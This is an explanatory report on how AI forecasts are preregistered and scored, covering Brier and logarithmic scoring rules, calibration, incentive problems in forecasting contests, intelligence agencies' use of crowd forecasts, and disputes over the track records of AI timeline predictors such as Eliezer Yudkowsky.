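# Preregistration and scoring of AI forecasts: who adopts them, who avoids them, and why

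## What preregistering and scoring a forecast involves

AI forecasts predict what AI systems will be able to do, how many people and firms will use them, and when. Researchers, company executives, journalists and amateurs all publish such forecasts. Preregistering a forecast means recording it, with its date and the rule for judging it, before anyone can know the outcome. Scoring it means comparing the stated probability with what happened and expressing the difference as a number. Both practices come from outside AI, mainly from weather forecasting and the study of political judgement.

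### From a prediction to a question

At the start of 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that during the year "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change what companies produce. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.) Nobody can settle whether this came true, because "may" is compatible with either outcome and Altman didn't specify how large a material change would be, how many companies it would affect or what data would measure it. His later predictions have the same form. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots that can do tasks in the real world". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this bold in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, with the caveat that it depends on the "may" and on what the other words mean.

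A forecaster who shares Altman's general view of AI in companies could put one part of it like this:

> Will at least 25% of US businesses report using AI in any business function, according to the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in the last collection period ending on or before 30 June 2027? The figure is the Bureau's first published national share of firms, not weighted by employment. If the Bureau changes the wording of its question before then, or publishes no figure for April to June 2027, the question is void. The probability recorded on 7 October 2026 is 60%.

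A forecast's resolution criteria are the written rule that specifies which observation, from which source and on which date, settles the question. The question resolves when someone applies that rule and records the answer as true, false or a number.

The 25% threshold leaves the outcome uncertain. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. Firms' plans have predicted adoption fairly well before. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9% of firms planned at the beginning of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that adoption at the end of June was in line with those plans.

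The source matters as much as the threshold, because measures of AI use differ widely. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* compared an employment-weighted estimate of 11% from the Census survey with 37% of Americans in a survey led by Jon Hartley of Stanford University and 40% of firms in data from the payments company Ramp. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reported a figure of 86% from a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through the bank's own training programme. A forecaster who didn't name a source could claim success at almost any level.

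The clauses about wording and weighting are needed because both choices affect the measured share of firms using AI. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services"; since then it has asked about any business function. EIG, a research group, gives 10% for September 2025 under the old wording and 17.3% under the new. A forecast of "15% of firms by the end of 2025" would have failed under the old wording and succeeded under the new, with no change in what firms did. Weighting makes a similar difference. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

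The rewritten question is also narrower than the original sentence. It concerns the use of AI of any kind, and a firm can use AI without producing more. To test the whole claim, a forecaster needs several questions, covering adoption, productivity and agents, and even together these only approximate it.

People who run forecasting contests routinely rewrite vague questions so that they can be resolved. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* told readers to replace "Will Congress do a good job?" with a question on whether its approval rating would exceed 40%, according to the first update of a named tracker after 1 December 2026. In the blog's discussion of the contest questions, one reader asked what would count as an AI-created song, and put the chance of success anywhere from 5% to 80% depending on the answer. Even carefully drafted questions sometimes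 cannot be resolved. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, started with 14,073 "proto-questions", whose general meaning was clear but which nobody could yet resolve, and kept 1,499 after refining and filtering. A person who resolved 100 of these by hand declared three void, one because a US government shutdown had halted data collection. About 8% of questions on Metaculus, a large public forecasting site, have historically been void.

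### Registering, scoring and publishing

Preregistering forecasts, scoring them and publishing a track record are separate acts. An economist who posts dated predictions with resolution criteria has preregistered them, even if nobody ever scores them. A bank may score its analysts' forecasts every quarter without showing the results to outsiders. A track record is a public set of resolved and scored forecasts that includes the failures, so a columnist who reviews only the predictions that came true has not published one.

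Preregistration prevents a forecaster from deciding afterwards what a prediction meant. Scientists use the same word for filing a study's hypotheses and methods before they collect the data. Scoring replaces an impression of having been right with a number that takes confidence into account. If an event happens, forecasters who gave it 55% and 95% get different scores, even though both thought it more likely than not. Publishing all the forecasts stops a forecaster from registering a hundred predictions privately and revealing only the best twenty.

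### Two scoring rules

The Brier score takes its name from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the U.S. Weather Bureau. Take N yes-or-no questions, and let pᵢ stand for the stated probability and xᵢ for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice those on most forecasting sites.

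The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = −(1/N) Σ ( xᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) )

The two rules diverge at extreme probabilities. A forecaster who gives 99% to an event that does not happen receives a Brier penalty of 0.98 and a logarithmic penalty of 4.6. At 100%, the penalties are 1 and infinity. Some writers reverse the sign and treat the score as a reward, though *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats it as a penalty, as this report does.

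Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reserve the term "strictly proper" for rules under which any other statement does worse, and both rules qualify. The proof for the Brier score takes one line. If the forecaster believes that the chance is q and states p, the expected penalty is

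q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term reflects the event's uncertainty, which the forecaster cannot influence. The term (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. For the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), so the penalty falls until p reaches q and then rises.

Some scoring rules that look sensible are improper, meaning that forecasters can expect a better score by misstating their beliefs. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) showed that some public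 platforms have used improper rules.

Gneiting and Raftery discuss the continuous ranked probability score for forecasts of a quantity, such as the percentage of firms using AI on a given date. This score adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, so a forecaster who came close gets some credit.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. Ten invented forecasts show how calibration relates to the scores.

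| Forecast | Stated probability | Happened? | Squared error | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 80% | No | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 6 | 40% | Yes | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 40% | Yes | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 40% | No | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 9 | 40% | No | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 40% | No | 0.16 | 0.51 |
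| Average | | | 0.20 | 0.59 |

Four of the five events at 80% happened, and two of the five at 40%, so the calibration is perfect. A second forecaster who said 60% for all ten events would also have been perfectly calibrated, since six of them happened, but would have had a Brier score of 0.24 instead of 0.20. The second forecaster lacks sharpness, the willingness to move away from the average when there is reason to. Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim of forecasting as the greatest sharpness that calibration allows.

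Real forecasters are often poorly calibrated too. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts. It rained half the time when the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, and 7% of the time when he had put it below 20%. The forecasts were informative, but the probabilities needed adjusting to match how often it rained.

A score is also hard to interpret without something to compare it with. In Brier's worked example, ten forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 30% would have scored a worse 0.42, and the forecaster had shown skill. In a desert, where it rarely rains, constantly forecasting the local frequency of rain would score close to zero. Someone who picks easy questions can likewise get a low Brier score without special ability. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when they cover the same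 set of situations.

### How many forecasts it takes

Even on identical questions, luck swamps moderate differences in skill for a long time. Suppose that every question has a true chance of 70%, that one forecaster always says 70%, and that another always says 60%. When the event happens, the better forecaster gains 0.07 on the other (0.16 against 0.09). When it does not, the better forecaster loses 0.13 (0.49 against 0.36). The average gain is therefore

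0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

per question. The standard deviation of the difference is about 0.09, or nine times the gain. The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so the expected gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions. Even then the observed gap has only an even chance of clearing that bar. To raise the chance to 80% takes about 660.

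A simulation in *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a post by a Metaculus employee, found similar results for questions of varying difficulty. It compared a perfect forecaster, who always knew the true probability, with others whose probabilities contained random error. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard test detected the difference less than half the time. In a tournament of 50 questions, a forecaster with a moderate amount of error beat the perfect one about 24% of the time. The problem is worse with more contestants. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) considers tournaments with many entrants, where the winner need not be among the most accurate.

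Someone with a dozen resolved AI forecasts has far fewer than these numbers. In the example above, the forecaster who says 60% has a better score than the one who says 70% about 28% of the time after twelve questions. At a dozen a year, 340 questions would take 28 years. AI questions are also rarely independent, since one strong new model can settle several of them in the same direction. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.3, twelve questions provide about as much information as three independent ones.

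A short record can still expose gross overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster gives 95% to each of twelve independent events and six of them fail to happen. If the probabilities were right, a result at least that bad would occur about once in 90,000 tries. A dozen forecasts may therefore be enough to discredit a forecaster, even though they are far too few to rank two sensible ones.

### Where the practice came from

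Meteorologists were well placed to score forecasts because they made a new one every day and learned the outcome soon after. Brier cites papers by W. E. Cooke in 1906 and Cleve Hallenbeck in 1920 that had already dealt with attaching weights or percentages to forecasts. Brier wanted to prevent what he called hedging. Under the scoring systems of his day, a forecaster could do better by studying the scoring formula than by studying the weather, so he wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to report anything but an honest estimate. Colleagues at the Weather Bureau who tried his score on six-hour rain forecasts complained at first. Brier attributed most of the complaints to misunderstanding, or to disillusionment at how seldom anyone could predict rain with much confidence.

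The theory of scoring forecasts came later. Gneiting and Raftery trace the logarithmic score back at least to I. J. Good in 1952, and say the term "proper" apparently dates to Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy in 1968.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock applied the method to politics. Starting in the 1980s, he asked 284 experts for probabilities on political and economic events and later scored their answers. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that the experts on average did worse than simple statistical extrapolation, and that famous experts did worse than obscure ones. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, then funded a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Competing research teams answered the same several hundred geopolitical questions, which met the need for many common questions. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers, won. It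 selected roughly the top 2% of its participants by measured accuracy in earlier rounds and called them "superforecasters".

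## How reputation and pay affect the willingness to be scored

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. But most forecasters also want other things, such as a job, clients, a prize or a reputation for knowing more than their rivals, which can give them reasons to misreport or to avoid being scored. Economists have developed a theory of these incentives and tested it mainly on professional forecasts of economic growth. Other evidence comes from forecasting contests, political experts and the US intelligence agencies. None of these studies covered people who forecast AI, so applying the results to them is an inference.

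### Reputation and the pull of the consensus

Suppose the public expects 20% of firms to be using AI next year. A forecaster has private evidence that on its own points to 30%, and she considers it just as reliable as the public information. Her honest forecast is 25%, halfway between the two.

Clients who assume that she is honest can work backwards from 25% and infer that her evidence pointed to 30%. When the true figure comes out, they will judge her by how close her evidence was to it, because they pay her for good evidence. She expects the figure to be 25%, so she wants them to think that her evidence pointed to 25%. To look well informed, she therefore has to report 22.5%, halfway between 25% and the 20% that everybody already believed.

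Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) set out this mechanism in *The strategy of professional forecasting* and examined what happens when clients understand it and stop taking forecasts at face value. According to *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2012), the forecaster can then credibly convey whether her evidence lies above or below the consensus, but not how far, so clients learn less than she knows even though they aren't fooled.

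Forecasters have this incentive to misreport only when there is a shared public expectation, because without one they have no consensus to move towards. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested this in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment in which evaluators compared each report with the true outcome and judged how well informed the reporter was. As the standard theory implies, reporters told the truth more often when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed they were honest, though some behaviour did not fit it.

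The mechanism also depends on clients eventually seeing the outcome, which limits how far forecasters can protect their reputation by staying close to the consensus. Marinovic and colleagues note that if clients never saw the outcome, a forecaster who cared only about reputation would repeat the prior expectation. Forecasts about AI several decades from now come close to that case.

Evidence from financial analysts is mixed. Marinovic and colleagues cite studies in which less experienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, as one would expect of people who still have to earn a reputation. They also cite studies in which analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus.

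### Publicity and the pull away from it

Forecasters have reason to exaggerate if the reward goes to whoever comes closest. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum modelled economists whose employers pay them partly for accuracy and partly for publicity. Those who forecast the correct figure share the publicity. All the economists in the model have the same information and agree on how likely each outcome is.

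If employers care only about accuracy, every economist reports the average expected outcome. If they care only about publicity, an economist who names the figure x can expect publicity worth

P × f(x) / n(x)

where P is the total value of the publicity, f(x) is the probability of x and n(x) is the number of economists who name it. Take 100 economists who agree that growth of 2% has a probability of 40% and growth of 3% a probability of 20%. They will spread out until 40 of them name 2% and 20 name 3%, because at that point either choice brings an expected hundredth of the publicity. Published forecasts can therefore differ widely even when the people making them agree.

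Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of US growth for 1976 to 1995 from *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a newsletter that surveys professional forecasters. They reasoned that an industrial company wants accuracy because it uses forecasts for its own planning, while an independent consultant needs publicity to attract clients. The independents' forecasts differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for industrial companies. Banks and securities firms fell in between. The type of employer explained about 10% of the variation.

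Straying from the consensus made forecasts less accurate, so a forecaster who wanted only to be accurate could have copied the published average. Of 38 firms that forecast regularly, only one beat that average over the whole period. Four beat it in the first ten years and ten in the next nine, but no firm did so in both.

The firms nevertheless kept submitting forecasts under their own names, partly because of how the press reported the results. *Business Week* printed a profile and photograph of the economist who had come closest the year before, and *Blue Chip* held an annual dinner for its winner. Reporters had good reason not to draw attention to the worst performers, since that would have discouraged firms from taking part. These economists accepted scoring when good scores were publicized and bad ones mostly went unmentioned, but a full track record would show the bad ones too.

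In the version of their paper published in 1999, Laster and colleagues linked the two rewards to two kinds of customer. Intensive users of forecasts monitor a forecaster's performance closely, while occasional users go to whoever did best last time. A commentator who writes about AI for a general audience mostly serves occasional users.

It is still unclear how much of the exaggeration is strategic. Marinovic and colleagues combined the reputation and contest motives in one model and fitted it to 1,318 growth forecasts that *Business Week* published for 1972 to 2004. The forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, about twice the 0.13 that would have minimised their errors. The estimated reputation motive was so small that it could have been zero. But overconfidence would also produce this excess weight, as Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*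 reports that individuals overreact to news when they revise their forecasts, and that people who do not call themselves professional forecasters do the same, which competition for clients can hardly explain.

Anonymous surveys should help distinguish the two explanations, because forecasters can't gain publicity from them. Marinovic and colleagues compared the *Business Week* forecasts with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia publishes without names. The anonymous forecasts were more spread out, which counts against the view that publicity causes the spread. But the comparison is imperfect because, according to people in the industry, forecasters often send the anonymous survey the same numbers they prepared for public release.

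### A prize for the best score

A contest prize distorts forecasts even when the organisers use a proper scoring rule. Suppose ten people enter a single-question contest in which the best Brier score wins the prize, and all of them believe the event has a 60% chance. If all ten report 60%, they tie and each has a one in ten chance of winning.

Now suppose one of them reports 70%. If the event happens, her Brier score is 0.09 and everyone else's is 0.16, so she wins alone. She believes there is a 60% chance of this. Her expected Brier score worsens slightly, from 0.24 to 0.25, but her chance of winning the prize rises from 10% to 60%.

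The others have reason to respond. One can report 80% and take her place, and another can go below 60% and win if the event does not happen. Once six people report 100% and four report 0%, nobody can gain by changing their report. Each of the six has a 60% chance of sharing the prize six ways, and each of the four has a 40% chance of sharing it four ways, so everyone's expected share is a tenth of the prize. The average of the ten reports is still 60%, although no entrant reported that figure.

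Organisers can reduce the problem by asking many questions, but entrants still have an incentive to gamble. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) describes this gamble as accepting a worse expected score to get a more variable one. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Kaggle, which runs machine-learning contests. Andrew Landgraf won its 2017 contest to predict the results of a college basketball tournament. He told Kaggle afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then looked for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

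*Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, a 2020 post by Sempere and a co-author, made the same complaint about public forecasting sites that reward only the top few. The Good Judgment Project also rewarded rank. Its superforecasters received free travel to a conference, according to Witkowski and colleagues.

Exaggeration mainly makes a score less informative about the individual forecaster. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model by Lichtendahl and others in which the simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones. An organiser who wants only a crowd estimate may therefore tolerate some exaggeration, but someone who uses the ranking to decide whom to trust has more reason to worry.

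### Contests that reward honest forecasts

The simplest remedy is to pay every entrant according to a proper score. Witkowski and colleagues say this rarely happens outside laboratories. A single large prize attracts more attention than many small payments, costs less to administer and sometimes avoids legal complications.

No contest that awards a single prize by a fixed rule can always give entrants a strict reason to be honest. The rule has only a finite number of possible results, while an entrant can report any probability between 0 and 1, so some changes to a report don't affect who wins.

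Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts bring better odds. For a single question with n entrants, each entrant's chance of winning is

(1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the squared error, so that higher is better. The chances always add up to 1. Since an entrant cannot influence the others' scores, the best way to raise her chance is to maximise her own expected score, and under a proper rule that means reporting what she believes.

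In the example with ten people, the one who reports 70% while the rest report 60% now has a 10.7% chance of the prize if the event happens and an 8.7% chance if it does not. Since she believes the event is 60% likely, she would estimate her overall chance at 9.9%, so exaggerating now makes her slightly less likely to win than the 10% chance she would have had by being honest.

The drawback is that luck largely decides the winner. Witkowski and colleagues show that, with one question and two entrants, no other design that encourages honest forecasts picks the more accurate forecaster more often (under some technical conditions). For many questions, they propose a separate lottery on each, with the prize going to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100%, but it can do so very slowly. Suppose that every question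 resembles the one in the example and the true chance is always 60%. The expected gap in lottery wins between the exaggerator and one honest rival would reach twice its standard error only after about 650,000 questions, compared with about 380 for a direct comparison of their Brier scores. Larger differences in skill would show up sooner, but *WOMAC* (2025), which proposes a different design, also objects that the lotteries add noise to contests that already have too much.

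To guarantee honesty, the version for many questions also requires that learning the answer to one question would not change an entrant's beliefs about the others. This condition would be hard to meet in AI contests, because a new model that does unexpectedly well on a mathematics benchmark would change most people's forecasts for programming benchmarks too.

### What audiences and buyers want

All of these models assume that somebody checks the forecasts. Fame doesn't seem to depend on such checks, since the best-known experts in Tetlock's study forecast so badly. His comparison doesn't show whether attention made experts overconfident or whether journalists preferred experts who were already overconfident.

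In an exchange of essays on the website Cato Unbound, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner described "hedgehogs", forecasters who interpret everything through one big idea and whose predictions did worse than random guesses. They were puzzled that companies and governments spend large sums on forecasts and almost nothing on checking whether they are any good.

The economist Robin Hanson argued in Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* that many buyers of forecasts want something other than accuracy. He had tried to sell companies internal prediction markets, in which employees trade contracts on questions such as whether a project will finish on time, and the contract price serves as a probability. The companies usually accepted that the markets were cheap and more accurate than their existing forecasts, but still didn't want them. He added that television stations do not usually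 choose weather presenters for their accuracy. A reporter had also told him that a large media company in Washington dropped a project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers weren't interested.

Hanson argues that people avoid scoring forecasts because they use them for purposes other than accuracy. Readers enjoy clever commentary and like to associate with impressive people, and hedgehogs are easy to understand and classify. Universities reward academics for mastering difficult methods. A manager who needs support for a project may prefer that nobody calculates its chance of meeting the deadline, because a low figure discourages the team and a high one lets it relax. The manager can also lose their job if the project fails and a written record shows that respected colleagues had doubted it.

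Hanson concluded that better scoring methods will achieve little unless people also think less of those who have bad records or refuse to keep any. He compared this with punctuality, which depends on how people treat latecomers as well as on accurate clocks. He proposed legalising bets on disputed questions and making it shameful to disagree in public while refusing to bet.

In the same exchange, the economist John Cochrane partly defended hedgehogs, arguing that an economy is too complicated for anyone to track every influence on it and that policy debates benefit from a few simple principles. If he is right, an audience can reasonably value a commentator whose forecasts are poor. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita blamed the public's preference for expertise, which he described as an accumulation of facts that does not amount to good judgement. He favoured statistical testing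 and game theory, and welcomed forecasting tournaments.

Hanson's evidence comes from his own sales attempts and what acquaintances told him. It shows that some buyers turned down accurate forecasts, but his account of their motives is largely conjecture, and testing it would require asking the buyers.

### Why US intelligence agencies left crowd forecasts unused

*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes how little US intelligence agencies used crowd forecasts. In 2010 the agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded in points instead of money. It collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, but one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it. No agency would take it over permanently, and its funding ended in 2020. The agencies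 had also paid for the Good Judgment Project's forecasts, but none of the officials interviewed knew of any attempt to use them in a finished report. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, has since urged the agencies to adopt crowd forecasting.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people with first-hand knowledge of these projects, including analysts, military planners, ambassadors and a National Security Advisor. The median interviewee had worked in government for 12 years. The researchers listed five possible obstacles in advance and sorted the answers by obstacle, counting an answer under more than one where it fit.

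| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers do not find numerical probabilities useful |
| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | Analysts and readers do not know how well the forecasts have done |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts have no time for a new system |
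| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrust methods they do not know |

Some interviewees described a fear of being scored. One speculated that middle-ranking officials would worry about the forecasts "because it would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". Another said that analysts dread second-guessing and avoid techniques that expose them to criticism. The 60% figure overstates how common this fear was, because it also includes people who complained only that nobody was in charge.

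The answers about lack of interest are closer to Hanson's argument. One official said that few important decisions depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%. Another thought the designers wanted to make intelligence "more accurate rather than more useful". Many who mentioned lack of interest believed that a single senior official asking to see the forecasts could have changed the analysts' behaviour. When asked, 60% favoured requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement. Opponents expected such a rule to produce box-ticking or resentment.

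The researchers found most of their respondents through their own contacts in forecasting, so the respondents may be friendlier to the method than their colleagues are. The researchers also inferred the obstacles from answers to a question about how future projects could become permanent.

The agencies may have had better reasons for their indifference than Samotin and colleagues allow. The claim that the market was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports comes from a 2018 study by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner. Intelligence reports rarely contain numerical probabilities, so five analysts who had not written the reports read them and estimated the probabilities the writers had in mind. These analysts had already recorded their own forecasts on the same questions, which could have influenced their estimates. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction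 market*, disputed the study's conclusion and considered the market's advantage unproven.

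## Prominent commentators who forecast AI without being scored

Scientists, writers and businesspeople have been predicting human-level AI in public since the 1950s, usually without anyone checking whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to judge the quality of these predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, using 257 predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

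### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a predictor gave a 50% chance, or the median answer of a group. If a predictor gave a date only for partial or superhuman AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged. For phrases such as "within thirty years", he had to judge whether the writer meant a range or an end date. A prediction made in 1970 would be recorded as 1985 if read as a range and 2000 if read as an end date.

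The predicted dates often lay fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts' predictions were no better than the non-experts'. They mention a common explanation for the popularity of the 16-to-25-year range, that a date about twenty years away makes a predictor's work seem relevant but is too distant to embarrass them during their career. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) again judged expert timelines to be poor.

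However, the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" or on something else, such as a model or a philosophical argument. As a result, an expert who presented a model counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on expert opinion could count as an expert. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

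Armstrong then recalculated the horizons for four groups, one of which was researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human abilities.

| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
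| All | 36% | 22% |

The data are sparse, but the groups seem to differ. AI Impacts, the research project that published Grace's correction, suspects a bias towards early dates, because optimists are more likely to become experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so the failed group could not include anyone who had predicted AI a century ahead. Similar horizons do not imply similar accuracy either, since a prediction of AI "in twenty years" was wrong in 1965 but could still be right if made in 2010. Armstrong and Sotala had only one predicted year for each forecast, so they could compare horizons but could not calculate Brier scores or check calibration.

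### The dispute over Eliezer Yudkowsky's foresight

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and is one of the best-known people warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single system that could play games and use language. Forecasters on Metaculus responded by moving their predicted arrival date for a weak form of AGI earlier. Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that he had spent his life watching others slowly move in "excruciatingly predictable directions" he had taken years before.

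The pseudonymous blogger Jotto999 (2022) objected in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky had given nobody the means to check his claims of foresight. Forecasters who want credit must register their forecasts in advance and word them clearly enough that people agree on whether the event happened. They must also state probabilities or other numbers, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck and cherry-picking. If Yudkowsky could see where the Metaculus estimate was heading, he could have entered his own forecast and had it scored on the site.

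Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, replied that Yudkowsky had never literally claimed a great track record. Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo believed his AGI forecasts were better than the typical one on Metaculus, but he admitted he had little record to prove it and thought outsiders could reasonably defer to Metaculus.

David Johnston, one of the Metaculus forecasters, said Gato surprised him because the question required a single system to handle both language and games, and he had doubted that anyone would bother to build one. When DeepMind did, he moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026. He was revising his view of researchers' priorities as much as of the pace of progress, so the change doesn't show that he had underestimated what AI could do.

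Yudkowsky had also claimed that his views had held up better than Robin Hanson's since their 2008 debate about whether a small AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Readers of Jotto999's post tried to settle this but could not. Zack Davis noted that Hanson had expected AI to use CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Language models have since proved Hanson wrong. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky had done better on this point. But he thought Yudkowsky's central idea of a handful of people taking over the world looked less plausible now that AI projects cost billions of dollars.

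Oliver Habryka answered that OpenAI had built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 with small teams. Ten months later Davis counted 290 names on GPT-4's list of contributors, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view. Davis did not regard any of this as a track record. He thought explaining afterwards why a view fits the facts was not much harder than arguing for the view in the first place.

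### Why Yudkowsky avoids years and probabilities

Yudkowsky had given his reasons six months before the dispute in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which attacked a report Ajeya Cotra had written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. According to *Biological Anchors*, an Astral Codex Ten review of the exchange, Cotra gave "transformative AI" a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky expected it earlier but offered few numbers of his own, and one critic called it bad manners to attack a clear forecast without making one.

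Yudkowsky described naming particular years as "cognitively harmful". A forecaster who names a year may become too certain of it, and an audience may remember the year without the doubt around it. But this is a reason to publish probabilities for several dates, as Cotra did, rather than nothing. Yudkowsky conceded that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050.

He also feared that any probabilities he put into words would be "stupider" than his intuitions. People sometimes judge well without being able to explain how, and putting such a judgement into a number could make it worse. But the research that Armstrong and Sotala reviewed found that experts perform best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody gets such feedback about the arrival of AGI. *Arguing against having probabilistic beliefs about events which are unprecedented* makes the related point that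 intuitions are only as reliable as the process that produced them. This is a good reason to distrust both a precise figure such as 37% and the intuition behind it. Jotto999 added that practice makes people better at stating probabilities, as Tetlock had found, and asked how Yudkowsky could know his intuitions were any good without testing them.

Yudkowsky also thought that dwelling on AGI timelines was bad for people's mental health and that others might cope less well than he did. A frightening date from a respected figure could cause distress without helping anyone. But as Jotto999 observed, Yudkowsky had been telling people for years that they were doomed. The concern also doesn't apply to narrower forecasts, such as his probability that an AI will pass a certain mathematics test.

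His defenders had a better argument for staying off forecasting sites. They said the decisive advance may come suddenly, so someone could be right about AGI without being able to predict the ordinary progress before it. One of them estimated that even a hundred forecasts of AI benchmark results would supply only 1% to 10% of the evidence needed to judge how well someone reasons about AGI. Jotto999 replied, plausibly but without offering data, that people who are well calibrated on three-year questions should have a better chance on thirty-year ones.

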